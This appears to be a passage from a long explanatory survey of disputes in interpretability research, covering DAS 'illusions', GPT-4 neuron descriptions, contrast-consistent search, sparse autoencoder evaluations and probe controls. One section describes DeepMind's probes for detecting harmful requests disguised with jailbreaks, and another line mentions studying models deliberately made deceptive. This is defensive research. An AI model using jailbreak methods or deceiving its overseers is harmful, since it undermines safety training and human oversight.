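The paper also offers an explanation for Hase and colleagues' result. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction, and that intervention fails when the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output is removed. ROME could therefore work in a layer that does not store the fact, by activating a dormant pathway.

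Makelov and Georg Lange did this research in SERI MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Neel Nanda had already used a close variant of the technique, so he had a stake in it. Geiger pushed back on the framing of the paper and helped write parts of it.

He and the other four inventors of DAS nevertheless published a rebuttal with two colleagues two months later, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They object both to the word "illusion" and to the experiments.

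Wu and colleagues' main counterexample is the copying network itself. Even the genuine direction, $h_3$ alone, contains a part that doesn't affect the output, because a change in $h_3$ and an opposite change in $h_2$ can cancel out. After removing that part, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test. But this figure depends on scaling, because the removal makes the direction shorter than 1, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. According to a footnote in their reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example it restores the output to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. Because the network has a single output number, the part of any direction that affects the output always points the same way, so this network is too simple to show whether the test works.

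The general point behind the counterexample is still sound. A layer's activations can naturally vary in ways that don't affect the output of the next weights, so a genuine direction can include a component that has no effect on that output.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Their own work with DAS had success rates of around 85%. They also point out that the percentage reduction in preference can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually share a task, so three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

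In a second group of experiments, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return one memorized answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiments with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

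The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues reran the name experiment and got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original figures. The groups disagree about whether a direction like the one in the MLP belongs in an explanation of the model. Makelov and colleagues think an MLP that seems to matter only when researchers patch part of it probably plays no role in the task. They concede that it could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that no accepted definition of a true explanation settles the question. Wu and colleagues consider such directions facts about how the network represents information.

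Checking whether the patched state could occur naturally doesn't settle this. In the copying network, the misleading patch produces $(3, 2, 1)$ and patching the genuine $h_3$ produces $(1, 0, 5)$. No input produces either state.

The reply also tested the name circuit with DAS. Leaving out two of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in layer 8 did the most damage, which supports the original account. But those two heads together reached a success rate below 20%. Wang and colleagues seem to have found the most important heads, but the information is spread over more heads than their description suggests.

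### Neuron explanations written by GPT-4

In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of what activates each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a description, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and calculated the correlation with the real ones. They wrote that a description with a score above 0.8 "accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior" according to GPT-4. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored that high.

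Four months later, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these best cases. They checked two things:

- Does the neuron activate on what the description covers? GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. The neuron activated on 64% of the examples.
- Does the description cover what activates the neuron? The researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit. Only 50% did.

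One neuron, described as "days of the week", activated on a sentence about Wednesday and on one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons.

OpenAI's scores did not reflect these errors because they were based on only ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. For example, if a neuron activates only on "2000", the description "the years 2000 and 2001" is wrong about half of what it covers, but the score suffers only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score did not indicate a better description.

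Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. For example, if a neuron described as representing years helps to complete "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about another year should change the answer. They found little or no effect. However, changing a single neuron may not be enough, because the model could spread the information over many neurons and still give the right answer when one of them changes.

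The researchers also trained a linear probe on 16 neurons with similar descriptions. It got an F1 of 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons got 0.69, so the descriptions did little to help locate a concept. This result fits the research program of the five critics, most of whom worked at Stanford. Three of them had invented DAS, which looks for information in combinations of neurons. The group still considers the descriptions useful for suggesting hypotheses, but not for decisions that depend on the descriptions being right.

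Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google had warned about part of the problem in 2021. They studied the language model BERT and, according to Makelov and colleagues, found that the texts that activate a neuron most can suggest conflicting meanings in different datasets. OpenAI drew its scoring excerpts from one collection of text, so its scores could not measure whether a description would hold for another.

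### Finding a model's beliefs without labels

A linear probe for truth normally needs examples that people have labeled as true or false. This is a problem if a model encodes facts that people don't know. In December 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. One of the colleagues, Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, had also worked on the name circuit.

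CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe reads the model's activations on each and outputs two probabilities, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, that the text is true. Training minimizes the sum, over all questions, of

$$\big[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big]^2 + \min\{p^{+}, p^{-}\}^2.$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalizes it for giving probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that a model's knowledge would satisfy these conditions and that few other features would.

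A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output $p^{+} = 1$ and $p^{-} = 0$ when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The loss compares the two answers only with each other, so it does not measure whether either is true.

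The proof does not show what CCS finds in practice. A linear probe may be unable to count letters, and truth might be the easiest feature to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on several models, including one that Burns and colleagues had used and DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. CCS did well on the standard task of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, as it had in the original study. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. CCS produced different probes depending on its random starting point, and many of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

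In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews and then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS now mostly predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may instead have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the proposed answer. Either way, it had not detected the model's own classification of the review. In a further experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted the answers Alice would give on texts about companies.

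Doubts about CCS had started much earlier. As Farquhar and colleagues recount, Huben suggested in the month CCS appeared that a model might contain many truth-like features, because it can play many roles. In March 2023, Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. Two months later, Emmons pointed out that a standard statistical method that ignores the consistency conditions had done 97 to 98% as well as CCS in the original data. Also in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone could not guarantee finding truth.

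Farquhar and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research. They thank Burns, who invented the method, and Roger, Emmons and Levinstein, who had criticized it earlier, for comments, so all four had a chance to respond before publication. Burns had suggested in 2022 that the truth-like features might be few enough to list and check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many people and groups believe. They expect later methods that don't use labels to have the same problem, but their experiments cannot establish that.

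### Refuted or narrowed

Farquhar and colleagues outright refuted Burns and colleagues' claim that few features besides knowledge satisfy the conditions. Any yes-or-no property can have zero loss, and a better experiment could not change that. The refutation does not affect Burns and colleagues' accuracy figures on ordinary prompts. Hase and colleagues refuted the assumption that causal tracing shows which layer to edit, at least for the models and facts they tested. That assumption had guided the design of ROME. Tracing may still show where information is during a run, and ROME still changes the answers it targets.

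Huang and colleagues retested OpenAI's neuron descriptions and refuted the idea that a high score means an accurate description of a neuron. OpenAI's own wording covered only the strongest activations, and the retest narrowed that claim rather than refuting it.

Miller and colleagues narrowed the claim about the name circuit, so any statement of its faithfulness now has to include the method used to measure it. Makelov and colleagues narrowed what a successful DAS search can establish, but they did not reject the method, because it worked well on the residual stream. The inventors of DAS dispute even this narrower criticism, but the two sides give compatible practical advice. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and confirming a direction's role with other tests, while Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

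## Who showed that sparse autoencoders fell short of what was hoped?

It was mostly the people who had built them. Beginning in September 2024, about ten papers and posts reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) distort concepts, perform worse than simpler methods, or score well on networks that have learned nothing. Many of their authors had earlier designed a type of SAE, trained SAEs for others to use, or published findings that relied on them. The best-known correction came in March 2025 from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Seven of the eight had released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, the year before.

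### What researchers hoped for

SAEs became popular in the autumn of 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed in October. Both teams worked with small language models. They found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, the Anthropic team trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers at OpenAI trained them on GPT-4.

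Judging by their title, Cunningham and colleagues claimed only that SAEs find features a person can interpret. That leaves open how many features an SAE misses and whether the model uses the ones it finds. Many researchers hoped for more. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, later listed the early hopes in an exchange that Sam Marks of Anthropic copied to the forum LessWrong. The hope was that SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally break a model's activations down completely. Marks came to think that many people had seen SAEs as a step toward "enumerative safety", which he understood as a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes.

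### Why nobody can check the latents directly

An SAE receives a list of activations $x$ and computes a much longer list of latent activations $z$, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the original list by adding up the directions $d_j$ of the active latents:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b,$$

where $b$ is a learned constant. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing $z$, to minimize the average of

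$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing $x$. The second penalizes latent activity, with weight $\lambda$. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once.

Neither term in an SAE's training objective refers to concepts. The hope was that the best way to rebuild activations from a few parts would be to use the same parts as the model. To test this directly, researchers would need a list of the model's real concepts, which nobody has. They have relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately an SAE rebuilds the activations and how well another language model can describe what activates a latent.

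A sparse autoencoder can fall short of what was hoped even when it reconstructs a model's activations perfectly. In September 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a fault they named feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. To see how the sparsity penalty can cause this, suppose a model represents "animal" as a direction $a$ and "elephant" as a direction $e$, both of length 1 and at right angles, so that a text about an elephant gives $x = a + e$.

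1. An SAE with one latent for each concept rebuilds $x$ with two activations of 1. The penalty is $2\lambda$.
2. Another SAE has a latent with the direction $(a+e)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. A single activation of $\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds $x$ just as well, and the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$.

Training therefore favors the second SAE, in which the "animal" latent no longer responds to elephants. Someone who looks at the texts that activate this latent will see dogs, cats and horses, and will probably mislabel it "animals", because those texts don't show that it misses elephants.

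This fault may be fixable. Smith and colleagues thought a later design, the Matryoshka SAE, had made substantial progress on it with a fairly small change to the training objective, but they were less optimistic about fixing all the known faults.

### The first practical tests

If an SAE separates a model's concepts, it should help with a task that people already care about. In early 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, could name only three studies where SAEs had helped, each of which examined a single example. SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier, exposed undesirable features in a model trained to predict people's preferences, and stopped a model from writing a certain kind of code.

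Kantamneni and colleagues knew of two negative results, both from 2024. Chaudhary and Geiger found that latents struggled to match plain neurons at separating facts. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons by holding the related latents at fixed values, but this worked less well than existing methods. Conmy later co-wrote the DeepMind post.

A third negative result came in January 2025 from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. Anthropic had steered Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and the demonstration was memorable because it obviously worked. But it did not compare SAEs with other steering methods, and in AxBench's comparison SAEs did not do well.

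Two other papers from early 2025 questioned whether SAEs find the model's own concepts. If they do, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points should learn much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose reported that such SAEs learn different features. Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs do not find "canonical" units, meaning a single correct set of concepts into which a model's activations divide. Their co-author Lee Sharkey had also co-written the September 2023 paper.

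*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) later compared the agreement between SAEs with the agreement between random dictionaries. In some experiments with limited computing power, the directions in separately trained SAEs were within 1.5% of the similarity expected by chance, even though the SAEs seemed to have finished learning to reconstruct the activations. More training might bring the dictionaries closer together, so this result can't be assumed to hold for the largest SAEs. It does show that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a stable dictionary.

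### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol tested SAEs with the random-network control that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps in 2018. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they randomized everything except the learned numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output. They also trained SAEs on the models as they were before training.

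They needed a comparison case in which the method should fail completely, so they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's input. The same word therefore had a different input each time it appeared.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from the texts that activated it. They then had the model judge from the description whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. The scores for trained and random networks were far closer to each other than to the scores for noise.

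The likely reason is that the text has structure before any network processes it. Even a random network turns the word "Wednesday" into similar numbers every time, so a latent can respond to "Wednesday" and get an accurate description. Heap and colleagues illustrated this with a simplified model. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $D$ is a set of directions and only a few entries of $z$ are large. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

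$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is again a combination of a few directions. A random layer can therefore preserve the sparse structure that an SAE looks for. They also found signs in small examples that random networks can strengthen this structure, and left open which effect matters more in a transformer.

The scores did not reflect one clear difference between trained and random networks. Each latent in a random network tended to respond to one token or very few, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, which would fit more abstract concepts.

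The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, nevertheless drew a conclusion about SAEs themselves, suggesting that they provide "limited insights into the computational structure learned by the underlying model". A year later, the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, was retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Its abstract says that the scores are similar "in many settings" and that a high average score does not guarantee much by itself.

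The criticism had shifted from the SAEs to the scores. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the token measurements in the first version had already shown that SAEs trained on real models pick up something that SAEs trained on random models do not.

### An advantage that disappeared

Kantamneni and colleagues published the broadest practical test of sparse autoencoders in February 2025. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

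To build an SAE probe, they ran the training texts through an SAE and picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then trained a simple classifier on those latents, usually 16 or 128 of them. As baselines, they trained five standard kinds of classifier, including an ordinary linear probe, on the model's raw activations.

With 113 datasets and many types of SAE, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. To keep this from inflating the result, the researchers imagined a practitioner who chooses a method for each dataset by its score on validation data, examples set aside for making that choice. They then compared how well the chosen methods did on new test data when SAE probes were among the options and when they were not. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and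 including SAE probes among the options made the average result slightly worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on harder problems, where they had a better chance of helping because relying on a few meaningful concepts might keep a classifier from learning chance patterns in the data. The researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs gave no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions.

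They also did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent had represented an English expression rather than the idea of a living room, so it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

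Some of their early results did favor SAEs. One latent seemed to reveal errors in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many sentences that activated this latent were labeled grammatical but were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers then found that they could also identify such sentences with an ordinary linear probe trained on the same faulty labels. In a dataset of human and AI writing, they noticed through another latent that the AI texts usually ended in a period and the human texts often ended in a space. They could have learned this from an ordinary probe too, since it responded most strongly to punctuation.

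The clearest reversal involved a 2024 claim by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting texts related to the misuse of biology. They had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues at MIT had so far used only the last token. When the MIT team tried Anthropic's approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

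But this compared SAE probes that could use the whole text with baselines that saw only its last token. Bricken and colleagues had also given their baseline the whole text, by taking the highest value of each plain activation, which works poorly because a single position in the list seldom means anything by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

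$$\sum_t \operatorname{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v).$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The learned list $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, the softmax makes these weights add up to 1, and $v$ detects the concept. With this baseline among the options, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

The drop doesn't prove that Anthropic's original result was wrong, because Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's dataset. SAEs still did better on a few datasets, and on the mislabeled CoLA sentences the single latent was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe. Overall, the evidence suggests that SAEs occasionally help with classification, but that practitioners could rarely predict when.

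### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind studied one task in more detail, detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful, even if the user disguises the request with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). The correct label depended only on the user's intent, not on whether the model refused. The team reasoned that an SAE worth improving should already be useful for something, and should at least come close to a well-built baseline.

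They expected SAEs to do well when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it uses all of a layer's activations, and can pick up many accidental patterns. They thought a probe on one or a few latents would be restricted to the important concepts and so would generalize better.

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and went as follows:

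1. For training, they took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and harmless ones from another collection called Alpaca.
2. They added four kinds of jailbreak to harmful prompts. They also put some of the alarming texts inside harmless instructions, for example by asking how many words a text contained.
3. For the out-of-distribution test, they used other collections of prompts, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions, such as repeating a text in capital letters.
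4. They trained both ordinary probes and SAE probes on the activations in layer 20, where the results were most reliable.

The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set, which left an SAE almost no room to improve on it.

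Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training set, though probes on several latents could. According to the post's summary, this takes about 20 latents, but the detailed results suggest that five or more close most of the gap. These larger SAE probes also did nearly perfectly on new prompts of familiar kinds. On out-of-distribution prompts they did worse than the ordinary probe, although the team had expected them to do better there.

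The team wondered whether their SAEs were unsuited to chat, because they had trained the original Gemma Scope SAEs on general text and not on a chatbot's answers. Training the SAEs further on real chat responses closed only about half the gap, and training new ones from scratch on chat data gave similar results.

Part of the problem was that the Gemma Scope SAEs discarded information about harmful intent that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations as rebuilt by the SAEs. On familiar prompts it scored 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations, but on out-of-distribution prompts it scored 0.048 lower.

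In one respect the comparison was unfair to the SAEs. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. An ordinary probe trained on the uncorrected data would probably have relied on the same differences and generalized less well, so the SAEs had improved the results of the method that outperformed them. Smith and colleagues disclosed this, but thought they could have found the differences without SAEs.

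The experiment doesn't show why the SAEs underperformed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done badly. These SAEs may also have learned the right concepts imperfectly or missed some of them. Or they may have represented accidental patterns just as clearly as meaningful ones, in which case a probe on a few latents would not favor the meaningful ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

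### What DeepMind stopped doing and what it kept

Smith and colleagues published their results in an informal post, where they said they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs. They planned to work instead on comparing models, on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and on models that reason at length before answering. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

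The DeepMind researchers kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring puzzling behavior and faulty datasets, and said they might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the main problems. They advised other SAE researchers to spend less effort on improving the balance between sparsity and accuracy, and more on finding and measuring the faults that make SAEs fail at practical tasks. They still considered interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem. Reporting the post as DeepMind giving up on SAEs, or on interpretability, would overstate it.

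### Did the experiment test the right thing?

Marks objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how well SAEs break down a model's activations. Even with a perfect SAE, he argued, a probe on a few latents might generalize no better than an ordinary probe.

He was largely right about the single experiment, and the critics had already conceded much of his point. Smith and colleagues had written that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues listed a similar doubt among the limitations of their study.

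Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had shown faults such as absorption and missing features, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He thought good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. He would have been satisfied with SAE probes that came close to the linear probe, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

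Marks accepted much of this evidence but thought some of it should count against interpretability as a whole, not just SAEs. He argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier gives no understanding of the model, so if one beats an SAE, the task did not need interpretability in the first place. Conmy wrote in the same exchange that he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work.

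Another reader on LessWrong pointed out that the experiment started from a human definition of harmful intent. The model might use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that had found the model's version would do worse than a probe trained on the human one. The reader suggested using SAEs to predict the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would better test whether latents match the model's own concepts, but it would not help a company detect harmful requests as people define them, and the DeepMind result still holds for that purpose.

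Nanda also said in the exchange that the experiment had tested one of the early hopes, that SAEs would represent concepts crisply and completely. He still thought SAEs were promising for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but considered this a weaker claim on its own.

### Good scores from partly random SAEs

By then it was doubtful whether the usual scores could distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. Smith and colleagues described an extreme hypothetical case in which an SAE has a huge number of latents that each respond to one particular pair of words, and a few latents that copy the activations. The copying latents do all the reconstruction and people can't interpret them, but the SAE still scores well because its average latent is easy to describe. They recommended giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

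In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues, from HSE University in Moscow and other institutions, tested the scores in two ways. They first built artificial activations from known directions. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions drawn from a set of 3,200. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each, and counted a true direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

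When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the directions. One found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9%, which showed that the directions could be recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably the case in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four types now accounted for 71% of the variation, so this usual measure of quality did not distinguish TopK from the rest.

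They then trained SAEs on real models, mainly the small Gemma 2 2B, while preventing parts of each SAE from learning:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent kept a random direction, and the SAE could learn only when to activate it.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent responded to a random pattern, and the SAE could learn only its threshold and direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

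The soft-frozen SAEs almost matched the fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could describe their latents, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept such as sentiment with a single latent. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about a city while leaving other facts alone.

These figures sound worse for SAEs than they are, because a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point $r$ can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$. Training can choose any direction $u$ at right angles to $r$, so the result can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to $r$. By comparison, two random directions in a model of this size, with 2,304 activations per layer, typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

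The fully frozen SAEs are a stricter control, and they scored lower than trained SAEs on some measures. They accounted for about 60% of the variation, compared with 85% for a trained SAE. On the test of changing facts, SAEs with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. But on the test of detecting a concept with a single latent, an SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as the trained SAE. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will match almost any concept reasonably well by chance, so a good score on the detection test is weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts. The test of changing facts still separates trained SAEs from random ones to some extent.

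Korznikov and colleagues similarly called their findings a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In another audit that year, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that two measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, were unreliable in their usual settings. Chanin, who had co-written SAEBench, advised researchers not to use them.

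### What the correctors had at stake

The reference lists of these papers show how many of the correctors had worked on SAEs before.

| Correction | Earlier SAE work by the same people |
|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues (2025) | Sharkey had co-written the September 2023 paper. Leask, Bussmann and Nanda had designed a type of SAE called BatchTopK. |
| Heap and colleagues (2025) | Lawson had trained SAEs on several layers at once. |
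| Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) | Rajamanoharan and Nanda had helped to design two types of SAE. Engels and Tegmark had used SAEs to study how models represent concepts. |
| Smith and colleagues (2025) | Seven of the eight had released Gemma Scope. |
| Korznikov and colleagues (2026) | All six had designed a type of SAE the year before. |

Most of these people are invested insiders, and Sharkey is an original author. Geiger, who had invented a competing method, is the clearest exception among the critics. Nanda co-wrote three of the five corrections in the table and was the main senior author of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. That study and the DeepMind post appeared within about a month of each other and share two authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

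The claim and its corrections also came from the same small community. Hoagy Cunningham worked on the September 2023 paper with help from MATS, the training program where Makelov and Lange studied activation patching. The study by Kantamneni and colleagues also came out of MATS. In their acknowledgments, Cunningham and colleagues thank Nora Belrose and Arthur Conmy for discussions, and both later published results against SAEs.

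These researchers' earlier investment in SAEs makes their negative results more believable in one way, because they had the skill to make SAEs work and good reason to want them to. When the first DeepMind results were disappointing, the team retrained its SAEs on chat data before accepting the results. But people who have built SAEs may also be inclined to blame the scores or the training method before the whole approach. Both Korznikov and colleagues and the second version of the Bristol paper direct their criticism at the scores.

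### Where SAEs are still useful

SAEs do best when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. A linear probe needs labeled examples of a concept, so someone must think of the concept first. An SAE gives a list of candidate concepts without needing labels. A glance at that list can expose a mistake, as the question marks in DeepMind's data show. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes can reveal such mistakes too, but acknowledged that SAEs are more convenient because a public website already has descriptions of many latents. An SAE can also separate several patterns in a dataset, while a probe finds only the most relevant one.

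Marks thinks sparse autoencoders can also help remove an unwanted concept when no labeled data isolate it. In a well-known test, a classifier that should predict people's professions from their biographies has learned to rely on gender. Researchers can look through the latents that affect its answer and switch off those that seem to be about gender, without needing examples in which gender and profession aren't correlated. Here too, a simple baseline later did well, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also removes much of the bias. Marks said this lowered his confidence in the method for harder cases, but he still thinks few other techniques could solve the general problem.

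Smith and colleagues write that researchers have also reported promising results using SAEs to make image generators forget concepts and to audit models for hidden problems. SAEs remain in wide use, and in 2026 Chanin still called them a core tool for interpreting language models. But when people can already define and label a concept, the evidence favors training a linear probe first, because a probe takes less compute and is usually more accurate.

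## When have authors corrected their own findings?

Authors who corrected their own interpretability claims mostly did so within a year, and they usually kept the data but narrowed the claim or changed its explanation. In one much slower case, Nick Cammarata helped to publish a claim in 2020 about a neuron in an image classifier that seemed to respond to both cats and cars. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron. Other researchers still dispute the new reading, and whether it is right matters a lot because the old one had helped to persuade the field that it needed tools such as SAEs.

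### Corrections within months

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning at Stanford reported that a simple probe could recover the grammatical structure of a sentence from a language model's activations. They trained the probe to find a linear transformation after which the distance between two words matched the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Later that year, Hewitt and Percy Liang published a control for probes in general. They worried that a probe trained on many labeled examples could learn a task from the labels alone, and that its accuracy would then show little about the model.

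Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always be a 7 and "ran" a 2. A probe can only get these labels right by memorizing which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

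A hypothetical probe that identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92% would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of its success might be memorization. Popular probes with a hidden layer had low selectivity, and linear probes were more selective. Testing probes on random labels also complicated comparisons between layers. In the early language model ELMo, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. These results did not refute Hewitt's earlier finding about grammatical trees, which he and Manning had already compared with baselines.

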